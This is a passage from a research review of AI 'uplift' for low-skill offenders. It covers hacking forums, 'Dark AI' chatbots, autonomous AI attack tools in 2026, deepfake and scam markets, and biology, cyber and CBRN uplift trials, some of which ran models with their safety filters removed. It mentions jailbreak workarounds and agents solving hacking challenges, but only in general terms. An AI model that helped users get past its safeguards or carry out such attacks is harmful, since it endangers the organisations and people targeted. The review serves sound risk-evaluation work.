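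The researchers then extended the search to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. That is about 11,000 matching threads a month in 2026, compared with about 2,600 a month before, though part of the increase may come from a change in what the archive covered. From January, forum members took up Claude for coding in large numbers, as legitimate programmers did. Newcomers still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. Other members announced that they had finished a project with AI, then found they could not make money from it, which supports the argument that writing software was not what held them back.

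Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI's largest effect on cybercrime might eventually come through the job market. If layoffs push skilled developers towards fraud, more people would have a motive for cybercrime, even if AI never taught a beginner to hack.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, found a similar gap between talk and use. It divides fraud into six stages, from building capability to extracting money. Talk of AI was concentrated in the early stages, and the Execution and Extraction stages together contained only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000. The study found only partial support for the common claim that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime. However, people may have more reason to discuss tools than to describe thefts in progress, so the low count in the late stages is weaker evidence of low AI use than it appears.

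### Selling AI to criminals

Some sellers have offered AI products made for crime, usually chatbots they claim have no safety restrictions. Hughes and colleagues call these "Dark AI". Sellers advertised new ones on most of the major forums until late 2024, and the press and security companies gave them a lot of attention. But the forum threads about them consist mainly of requests for free access and speculation about the future. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used them to learn to hack or to make working tools.

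Other research helps to explain why. Lin and colleagues, whose 2023 work Hughes and colleagues summarise, found that the 212 such services they examined ran on eight underlying systems. The self-described developers of one well-known product eventually admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot, and that anyone could get the same results from a free model or a widely known workaround. These sellers added little skill of their own, so customers had little reason to keep paying them.

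Mainstream chatbots became harder to misuse. After late 2024, forum members complained that methods for getting round the safeguards usually worked for only a few days or a week. Models that people run on their own computers do not become harder to misuse in this way, but members found them slower and much less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards work against beginners because they add enough trouble and cost to stop misuse from growing, though a determined person can get past them.

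The price of a specialist's service may be a rough measure of how well ordinary tools' refusals work, because specialists can charge for what those tools refuse to do. In 2023, one forum member was selling fake nudes at $1 a picture or $75 for 90. A year later, the average nudify site in Gibson and colleagues' audit charged 31 cents a picture. Weaker safeguards could explain the drop, but so could cheaper computing and more competition. The measure works best for a product whose other costs are stable.

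### Offenders with little skill

The forum study can miss people who never visit a forum, but AI companies see some of them. The clearest example from 2025 is in Anthropic's August threat report, which describes a seller based in Britain who offered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have made the working parts without Claude.

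If that judgement is right, AI enabled someone who would previously have had to buy ransomware to sell it instead. The seller gained real ability, but the customers gained much less because they could already rent ransomware from others. The case fits vibercrime, in which more sellers enter the market but its structure stays the same. Hughes and colleagues also saw sellers advertising products made with AI help, and considered them fairly trivial.

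AI companies' reports are hard to assess because the companies choose which cases to publish and rarely release the data. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a cyber-espionage group had used its coding assistant to automate much of an operation. Outside researchers questioned how autonomous the attack had been, and others pointed to a high failure rate. A company that sells AI models may benefit from showing that it catches criminals and that its models are capable.

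In October 2026 police in Seoul announced the arrest of seven people who had allegedly stolen 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, including hospitals and private academies. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that the group demanded 360 million won in total from 38 of the organisations. The alleged ringleader, aged 32, had no formal background in computing. According to 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, he told investigators that he had taught himself from YouTube videos and blogs. But he had also carried out simulated attacks for a security company from 2019 to 2022.

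The group broke into roughly 30 organisations in the year before its alleged ringleader adopted AI tools at the end of August 2026, then into 60 in 44 days. Its rate rose from two or three break-ins a month to about 40. Some of the rise could have other causes, such as easier targets or more hours of work, and investigators may have found more traces of the recent break-ins. Police said an operation of this size used to require a whole hacking group. The alleged ringleader did have six alleged accomplices, though the police account credits one hacker with the break-ins.

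Teenagers are the closest thing to beginners in the police cases. In July, Japanese police accused a 15-year-old of using ChatGPT to develop software for an attack on the film company Bandai Namco Filmworks. The attack disrupted the company's services and deleted over 46,000 accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026). The suspect's age does not prove that they needed the help, since teenagers committed serious cybercrime before chatbots existed. In October, Spanish police arrested a 16-year-old suspected of being the main operator of a group called KillSec, as part of an investigation into about 1,000 ransomware attacks over two years. The Straits Times' *Spanish police arrest 16-year old leader of hacker group in Europe-wide probe* (2026) mentions no role for AI.

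### Autumn 2026

The forum data end on 10 July 2026. That summer a developer released a free program that uses AI agents to test an organisation's defences by attacking them. The user sets a goal, and the software plans and carries out the steps against many targets at once. Attackers adopted it within weeks. The developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies had already spread. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 installations visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the installations belong to researchers and legitimate security testers.

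On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use such tools. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that, according to the agency, the tools exploit no new weaknesses and give attackers no new capability. They are cheap, quick and exhaustive, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. They are also easy to detect, though future versions may not be.

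The FBI issued an alert in November and a public warning on 5 December. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the current US government's term for AI.) The FBI named no victims and announced no arrests, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

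Companies have published more exact figures than the government agencies, but they also have products to sell:

| Source | What it sells | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Security software and investigations | A China-based group targeted over 200 organisations and planted malware at nine |
| Microsoft | Cloud services and security products | A group aligned with the Chinese state tried to sign in to over 2,250 customers' cloud systems |
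| Google | Cloud services and security products | An AI system stole thousands of logins in under six hours |
| NCSC | Nothing (British government) | "A marked rise", without a count |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Nothing (US government) | "Numerous" incidents, without separating attempts from break-ins |
| FBI | Nothing (US government) | Campaigns since at least October, without a count |

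The Google case comes from IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026). Agencies and companies also repeat one another. The FBI said in its November alert that some attackers had gained privileged access to an organisation less than three hours after first targeting it. Microsoft had published the same figure in October, so the two statements are probably one piece of evidence.

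CrowdStrike's figures are a rare indication of how often attacks succeed. The attackers placed malware at nine of more than 200 targets, a success rate of under 5 per cent. That may be good enough for a group that can attack hundreds of organisations at once, but might not be for one that had to attack each by hand. The main change seems to be that each person can attempt more attacks.

### Does the forum study's conclusion still hold?

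Hughes and colleagues found no evidence that AI had seriously disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime up to mid-2026. The autumn attacks came later, so they do not contradict this conclusion, but they mean it cannot be relied on to describe December 2026. The finding on safeguards is probably now its weakest part. That finding rested partly on free models being much less capable, whereas the NCSC attributes the new attacks' low cost largely to "cheap, capable open models" and illegally resold access to other models.

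The finding that AI mainly helps skilled people has held up better. In a November alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI said that the new software lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets. But most of the offenders identified so far, including two groups linked to China and a former security tester, had more expertise than that. Nobody has publicly identified who stole the data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that police did not know whether it was one person or a group.

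Hughes and colleagues also argue that if AI had given forum members large gains, other members would have started selling tools, guides and adaptations. They found very little of this. But attackers do not need to buy a program on a forum if they can download it free, and members who asked for custom AI bots were already being told to use the mainstream companies' agents. So little selling could mean that AI is not useful to criminals or that they get it elsewhere.

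Official statements do not establish whether the total number of attacks has risen. Suppose criminals made 1,000 attacks a month in both spring and autumn, using AI in 50 of them each month in spring and 400 in autumn. An agency would rightly report a marked rise in AI attacks, although the total had not changed. On 3 November, the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. The number of weaknesses being discovered had surged, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number attackers exploited, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

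Agencies could settle this by publishing monthly counts of all break-ins, separate from failed attempts, and marking which involved AI. Victims' reports alone would not be enough. In the Seoul case, only 15 of about 90 organisations had reported damage when police announced the arrests.

Evidence about the offenders would be needed to show that beginners have taken up cybercrime. Police could record whether each person they arrest had hacked before, worked in computing or bought criminal services. AI companies could publish how many of the accounts they ban belonged to people who seemed unable to do the work themselves. They would need to count all such accounts, since a few striking cases don't show the proportion.

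Prices and sales on the forums could show whether software is replacing the specialists who sell access to hacked networks. If both had fallen since September, customers would probably be using the software to break in themselves. If prices had fallen while sales rose, the specialists would more likely be using it to supply more customers. Prices alone would not be enough to tell, because access would probably become cheaper in either case.

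## What uplift trials have tested with novices

Cybercrime happens every day, so researchers can look for beginners among the criminals. Biological attacks are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence about whether AI has made them easier. For harms this rare, the closest substitute for field data is an uplift trial, in which volunteers do a harmless version of the work or plan the harmful version on paper.

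Trials can also identify causes, which field data often cannot, as the competing explanations for the fall in requests to Grok showed. If researchers randomly choose who gets an AI system, the groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a large enough gap in their results can be attributed to the AI. For rare, severe harms, no other method gives better evidence of cause.

### How a trial runs

In the summer of 2025, Active Site ran a laboratory trial with METR that tested 153 novices, the largest trial of its kind with public results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes each step.

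1. The team advertised at universities around Boston, on social media and at community events. It accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory methods. Four in five of those who joined were undergraduates.
2. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI before learning which group they would join.
3. An independent statistician assigned people at random, 77 to a group with AI and 76 to a group with only the internet.
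4. Everyone worked on laptops and phones that the team supplied. The internet group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read forums but not post on them. The AI group had all of this plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.
5. Participants got an equipped laboratory and a goal for each of five harmless tasks, which resemble parts of the work of making a virus. They received no instructions and could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions.
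6. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from tested it against a fixed standard.
7. Analysts compared the groups on a main measure that the team had registered before the trial began.

The measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the first rate to the second, called the risk ratio, was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The p-value was 0.76, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group a result at least this good about three times in four.

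### One task too easy, another too hard

A trial can't detect uplift if most people can do the task without AI, or if almost nobody can do it even with AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, in which the task proved too easy. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a common procedure that takes about three days. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model, and five had only the internet.

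On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time on the first attempt and half the time after the second. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot may overstate what unaided novices can do.

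Romero-Severson and colleagues, who do not claim a firm result, argue that uplift studies should record how AI helps or misleads people, because a small study of such varied volunteers is unlikely to produce statistically significant results. In their early tests with a version of ChatGPT that handled video and sound, for example, its instructions often included pressing a red button on machines that had none.

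The Active Site trial had the opposite problem, with so few people in either group finishing the core tasks that it could easily have missed a large effect. When planning the trial, the team assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish. Experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, expected 12 and 27 per cent. If AI had really raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the increase. By a standard approximation, an 80 per cent chance would have required more than 300 people in each group.

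Other measures suggest that AI gave some help. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, though the steps are not independent, because someone who fails an early step cannot reach the later ones. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The team added this analysis after the low completion rates became clear, which is a reason for caution. Still, the upper end of the range makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled novices' chances on such a task.

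The trial also measured how well novices do without AI, which experts had strongly disagreed about. METR reports that the result surprised most of the specialists and led several to lower their estimates of the risk. If a later trial finds a big gain, researchers can measure it against this baseline.

### Answers on a screen

Models of the same generation helped far more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on difficult questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions over two months, using AI on alternate tasks. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each, with or without AI.

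The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio, meaning that their ratio of right to wrong answers was 4.16 times higher. An accuracy of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by 4.16 gives about 4 to 19, or 18 per cent. Accuracy therefore rose about three and a half times, which is still a large effect. The confidence interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) leaves little doubt that the effect is real for these participants, but it is less certain for novices in general because ten people did all the written work.

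Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of questions where a comparison was possible. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. The comparison is better evidence of how useful AI is than of how much the novices learned, because on most question sets the best model scored higher on its own than the novices did with its help. On two of those sets, the models alone scored 49 and 61 per cent, while novices using AI scored 25 and 42 per cent.

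AI did not improve scores on one task, for which the researchers gave everyone the published paper it was based on. The group without AI scored 58 per cent and the group with AI scored 53 per cent. Much of AI's value on the other tasks may therefore have come from finding the right source. Someone who already has that source, or can pay a person who knows it, may gain much less from AI.

The difference between the two studies fits the idea of a limiting step, because a task on a screen is finished once the novice has the right answer, while in a laboratory the novice still has to carry out the procedure by hand. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

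### A hacking trial and its retest

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a similar trial with lower-skilled hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 people, half of them with AI chatbots, attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

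On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Novices' gains were largest on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. Among these trials, this result comes closest to measuring participation, but it covers only people who had already agreed to try.

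In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 per cent of those had to follow up three times or more. This trial tested what a member of the public could get from the products on sale. Active Site had removed its models' filters, so its trial tested what a novice could get if the safeguards failed.

The hacking results were already out of date when RAND published them on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that can carry out a task by itself. Using models available in April, it solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge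 and stepped in only when the program got stuck.

The retest was not an uplift trial, because it had no novices and no comparison group, and nobody was defending the target systems. Even so, it shows that a trial's result may mean little once the product changes. The novices using chatbots had to carry out each step themselves, and the newer program removed most of those steps.

Gressel and colleagues replaced the scammer entirely with a language model in their week-long WhatsApp experiment, so it did not measure how much AI would help a novice run a scam.

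### Planning an attack on paper

Researchers cannot let volunteers carry out a mass-casualty attack, so several trials test only the planning. In an early RAND study, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with a 2023 chatbot and some without, and the two groups' plans were about equally viable.

Amazon has since run a much larger trial. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased model with 527 people across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Each participant played a fictional attacker with a one-page life story, a set target and a fixed budget, which was $7,500 in three of the four scenarios. Participants were to be people with a little relevant education, typically one college course but no completed degree in the subject. (The nuclear scenario had no minimum.)

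One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. The other two groups took part for only one day, one with the model and one without. This let Amazon separately measure how much the model helped people write a plan from nothing and how much it helped them improve an existing plan. Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether AI had contributed.

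Amazon defined "material" uplift in advance. AI-assisted plans had to beat the others by at least a tenth of the scale on at least one measure, and the difference had to remain statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures. The gain also had to appear in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this test.

Experts also judged the model's instructions, rating 19 to 69 per cent of the sampled AI-assisted work as expert-level or better, depending on the type of attack. A model can therefore give expert-quality instruction without making novices' plans much better than a search engine would.

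The definition of material uplift requires two separate comparisons to agree, so it produces few false alarms but will miss some real gains. In the chemical scenario, people who revised their plans with AI improved the non-scientific parts, but Amazon did not count this as material. How strict such a rule should be depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one, which is not a statistical question.

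### What happens after the result

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have published safety policies that tie a model's release to risk thresholds, typically by requiring stronger safeguards before the public can use a model that crosses one. These policies began as voluntary commitments, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes itself as voluntary. But Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act now requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that laws in California and New York require companies to report their evaluations publicly.

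After the radiological result in its trial, Amazon trained the model on examples meant to prevent that kind of help and updated its content filter. It then repeated the test and found that the model no longer crossed the thresholds. Gupta and colleagues stress that their results describe the model before these changes. Outsiders have to trust Amazon at each stage, because it set the thresholds, ran the trial and decided when the problem was fixed.

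*Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven AI developers, describes an Anthropic study in which groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, the gain Anthropic found was one reason it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers, which did not include Amazon.

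Anthropic's decisions now depend less on trials with novices. It treats Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model, as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, which is the lower of two thresholds in its policy. The higher threshold concerns new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Trials with undergraduates cannot show whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers, which is the test Anthropic uses, according to MCNAIR's outside review of the same decision for a later version, Mythos 5.1.

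Trials can also take too long to inform a release, because a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year of work and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR therefore proposes running trials separately from releases, about twice a year, to help companies interpret the quicker tests they run on every model. If a trial found a problem after launch, the company could tighten its safeguards. This would not work for downloadable models, because a developer cannot take back the copies.

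### Who stood in for the low-skill actor

The trials differ in whom they recruited, how long those people had and what the comparison group could use:

| Trial | Stand-ins for the low-skill actor | Time allowed | Comparison group's resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory employees new to this kind of work | About three days, two attempts | Internet, plus an expert's help when stuck |
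| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 39 sessions of four hours | Internet, without AI or messaging |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices, some experienced in testing AI | Up to 13 hours on a task | Internet, without AI |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people in several skill tiers | Eight hours | No AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people, most with a little relevant study | One or two days of planning | Search engine |
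| Anthropic | Contractors, 8 to 10 in a group | Up to two days | Basic internet resources |

None of the participants wanted to do harm, and their incentives to try hard differed between trials. Active Site paid by the hour and added a bonus for completing the study. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people who answered their written questions by the hour, with no bonus for right answers. The researchers regard this as a safeguard because it gave participants little reason to cheat by using AI when they were not supposed to, but it also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question. A real offender might work for months, or might give up after an afternoon because nobody was paying, so the trials could err in either direction.

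Amazon used fictional attackers to try to make up for participants' lack of motive. An attacker's life story can explain that person's motives to a student, but it is unlikely to make the student share them. Paskov and colleagues also warn that average results can mislead in these trials, because the concern is often a rare and unusually determined person.

People in the comparison groups could not hire skilled producers. Active Site blocked email, chat apps and posting on forums to prevent outside help. That is a sensible way to model a lone person working on a biological weapon, who would take a great risk by asking for help, but it would be a poor model of an ordinary cybercriminal, who can rent an attack.

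Anthropic holds that researchers should compare AI with the most easily accessible alternative, which for biological weapons it takes to be the internet. The most easily accessible alternative for Hugh Nelson's customers was buying from him.

### What can go wrong inside a trial

Paskov and colleagues asked 16 specialists about 16 studies, seven of which concerned misuse by an attacker. The median study had 110 participants. Several problems the specialists described are much worse in trials of AI than in trials of medicines, which doctors developed randomised trials to test.

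The AI model being tested can change during an uplift trial. A specialist in a hacking study noticed that the same model had begun to refuse many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If everyone receives the change at once, the groups can still be compared, but the result no longer describes any single model. Active Site's participants received new models on days 28 and 35 of its trial.

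People in the comparison group can also get AI on their own, whereas people in a drug trial can rarely get the experimental drug. Active Site blocked AI on its own devices and network, and in a final survey only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group said they had used AI for help. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions. Participants also know whether they have AI, so confidence or disappointment may affect how long they persist.

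People also differ in their skill with AI, and they improve over time. In the Active Site trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined photos of their experiments. But people who used AI more were not noticeably more successful, so lack of practice may not explain the weak result. A trial this year measures what today's users get from today's models, while a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what people will get from it after two years of learning to use it.

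Three of the 16 studies will probably remain unpublished for commercial or security reasons. One specialist complained that published summaries often leave out whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or a long planning exercise. Readers need these details to interpret a finding of "no uplift."

Finally, each trial tests only one route, divided into tasks, so a finding of no uplift does not rule out uplift on another route. Active Site also supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one project. Someone working alone would have to find a laboratory and materials, do the tasks in full and join the steps, so even a large gain on the tested tasks might add much less to the chance of an attack. Forecasters seem to agree. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters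 and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely.

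## How uplift studies could model low-skill actors

Trials with novices measure how well they can do a hard task themselves. But many people who commission abuse or work in scams never did the hard part, because they paid a producer or copied someone else's script. Researchers could model these people better by starting from what happened when software took over the skilled work.

| Case | Skilled step that software took over | Was it the limiting step? | Volume | People targeted | Who controls supply |
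|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudify sites | Collecting pictures and running a face-swap program | Largely, along with price and having to ask a stranger | Up by an unknown factor, with about 40 million visitors a month | Classmates and colleagues as well as actors | Site operators and their suppliers |
| Grok on X | Finding a tool and posting the result | Largely, for public requests | About 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, then far fewer | Women who had posted a photo | One company |
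| 4chan requests | None for requesters, who still need a producer | Yes, producers' time | About 410 requests a day | Mostly private individuals | A small group of producers |
| Family-emergency scams | Imitating a relative's voice | No | Recorded losses of about $5 million in 2025 | Parents and grandparents, as before | Cloning services |
| Romance-baiting scams | Writing fluent messages in the victim's language | Partly | No reliable count | People in more countries | Syndicates that depend on AI companies |
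| Hacking | Planning and running attacks | Rarely until mid-2026, unclear since | More attacks that use AI, total unknown | Organisations with weak defences | Nobody, once copies of a free tool spread |

### What is left to do once the tool has finished

A sexual deepfake can harm the person in it as soon as someone else sees it. The user of a nudify tool only has to forward the picture, so easy production removed the main limit on this abuse. A scammer with a cloned voice still has to reach someone with savings, keep them convinced and move the money past banks and police, and those steps limit the amount of fraud.

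How much one-click tools help a low-skill actor depends more on the purpose of the fake than on the technology. An extortionist who makes a fake nude still has to frighten the target into paying, so making the picture is one step among several.

Researchers who test a single step can therefore overestimate or underestimate uplift. In the earlier invented example, a scammer could make 30 ordinary calls an hour or three with a cloned voice. Even if the clone persuaded people 7.5 times as often, the scammer would have three-quarters as many victims an hour (7.5 × 3/30). A trial that measured only persuasion would show a large gain, although the scammer's income had fallen by a quarter. For sexual deepfakes, a trial that measured only completion would probably understate the uplift.

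### A worked example that starts from 4chan

Cui and colleagues found a matching deepfake for 22.6 per cent of the requests on 4chan. That is a measured value for the share of attempts completed, one term in the equation for incidents. All the other inputs below are assumptions.

| Situation | People with a motive | Participation | Attempts per person | Share completed | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
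| Requesters depend on producers | 100,000 (assumed) | 5% (assumed) | 2 (assumed) | 22.6% (measured) | 2,260 |
| A tool completes nearly every attempt | 100,000 | 5% | 2 | 95% (assumed) | 9,500 |
| More people also try | 100,000 | 15% (assumed) | 2 | 95% | 28,500 |
| Each person also tries more often | 100,000 | 15% | 10 (assumed) | 95% | 142,500 |

Researchers running a completion trial would recruit volunteers and tell them how many pictures to make. They would see completion rise from 22.6 to 95 per cent and report that the tool made people 4.2 times as successful. Incidents in the example rise 63-fold, however, because three times as many people each try five times as often. The trial would not measure that additional factor of 15.

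The 4chan figure may be too low, but the trial would miss a factor of 15 even if the true rate were twice as high. It would then find a 2.1-fold gain while incidents rose 31.5-fold. If requesters had instead used paid sellers who delivered 95 per cent of the time, the trial would find no gain, and incidents would still rise 15-fold.

The total depends on how newcomers behave and what researchers count. If the 10,000 newcomers make only four attempts each while the original 5,000 make ten, there would be 85,500 incidents, 38 times the starting figure. Researchers could also count the people depicted instead of the pictures. If every participant picks two people both before and after the change, and the tool lets them make five pictures of each, the number of people depicted rises from 2,260 to about 30,000, or 13-fold. Having five pictures in circulation may not harm someone five times as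 much as having one, so the 13-fold figure may be the better guide to harm.

A factor of 15 is not a forecast, and the nearest real comparison is Grok. Recorded requests for it to alter women's clothes or appearance ran at 15,000 a day or more during the surge and about 1,200 a day in February, a ratio of at least 12. News coverage and imitation probably inflated that ratio. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), an interview study of people who work in online safety, offers weaker evidence on participation. Interviewees worried about teenagers using nudify apps, and one expected "more individual fraudsters coming out". These are informed expectations, and the study did not count offenders.

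### What counts as the risk that already existed

Whether a tool adds a little or a lot depends on the starting point. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose a way to describe it for AI models that anyone can download. They call the extra risk that a model adds to what people could already do its marginal risk, and divide the analysis into six steps:

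1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of what the model adds.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They assessed seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and judged six incomplete. They also tried the method on two cases, sexual deepfakes and software that finds security flaws automatically. They judged the marginal risk considerable for the deepfakes. They judged it low for the software in early 2024, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI as well.

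In assessing deepfakes, Kapoor and colleagues gave weight to how much easier a tailored model was to use for people without expertise, although people could already make fake nudes with Photoshop or a Telegram bot. An analyst who asked only whether people could already get such images could have concluded that new models added little. An uplift study should similarly describe existing risk by how many people of each kind commit the harm now, because a product can be available for years while few people bother to get it.

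The security case shows why the sixth step is useful. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now attributes the low cost of this autumn's automated attacks largely to cheap open models. Those attacks involve more than finding flaws, so they do not refute the 2024 judgement, but they are a reason to redo it.

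*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison at release cannot settle how much harm follows, partly because users can later retrain a model to weaken its safeguards, and it recommends explicit triggers for evaluating a model again. For nudify tools, a sensible trigger would be the appearance of a website or app that lets people with no skill use the model.

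Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model, because it does not compare the risks with the benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

### A comparison group that can hire someone

Most misuse trials compare AI with the internet. When people already buy a harmful product or hire someone to make it, researchers should add a group that has internet access and money to do the same. A trial on sexual deepfakes could ask participants to obtain a harmless substitute, such as a picture of a consenting volunteer in a spacesuit. One group could use only the internet, another could also pay someone to make the picture, and a third would get a one-click tool.

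Comparing the tool group with the commissioning group would show what the tool adds for people willing to pay a stranger, and comparing it with the internet-only group would show what it adds for people who cannot or will not pay. A study that made only the internet comparison would not distinguish between these two kinds of people.

Researchers could simulate an abuse market, since they could not send participants to a real one. Staff could play sellers and use the prices, delays and response rates that field researchers have recorded, such as an average price of $87.50 and a first reply within 16 hours on MrDeepFakes. On a simulated free request board, staff would answer only about a quarter of requests. Real requesters also fear that a seller will cheat or report them, and a simulation would remove most of that fear. Asking participants to explain an embarrassing but lawful request to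 a stranger might preserve some of the discomfort.

A third group also makes a study more expensive. The Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people, or about $12,400 each, so another 76 people at that rate would have added around $940,000. Tests of image or voice tools would cost much less because they need no laboratory. Researchers would need to update the simulated market as prices change, because a 2023 price list would make a 2026 tool look more useful than it is.

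### Testing the finished product

Trials usually give novices a chatbot and ask them to use it for each step. RAND's hacking trial shows the problem with this, because in a retest an AI agent solved in under an hour the challenges that many people with chatbots had failed. Someone who uses a nudify site never interacts directly with the model behind it. A more realistic trial would give novices the finished tool.

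The one-click tool that novices would use may not exist yet when a company has to decide whether to release a model. Researchers could therefore test in two stages. A few skilled people would get the new model and a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to build the simplest tool they could for a harmless version of the task. Novices would then use that tool. Nudify services developed in the same way, with a few skilled people building something that millions of unskilled people could use. A trial that recruits only novices would miss this process, even if the novices were representative.

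The builders' time adds to the cost, and two weeks may be too short to predict what a business would make in a year. For some harms the tool itself would be dangerous, and leaking it would cause the abuse the study was meant to measure. Researchers should use this design only where a harmless task can stand in for the whole product, which rules out working malware and weapons. Buying an existing abuse service for the test would also give money to its operator.

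### Choosing participants and scoring their work

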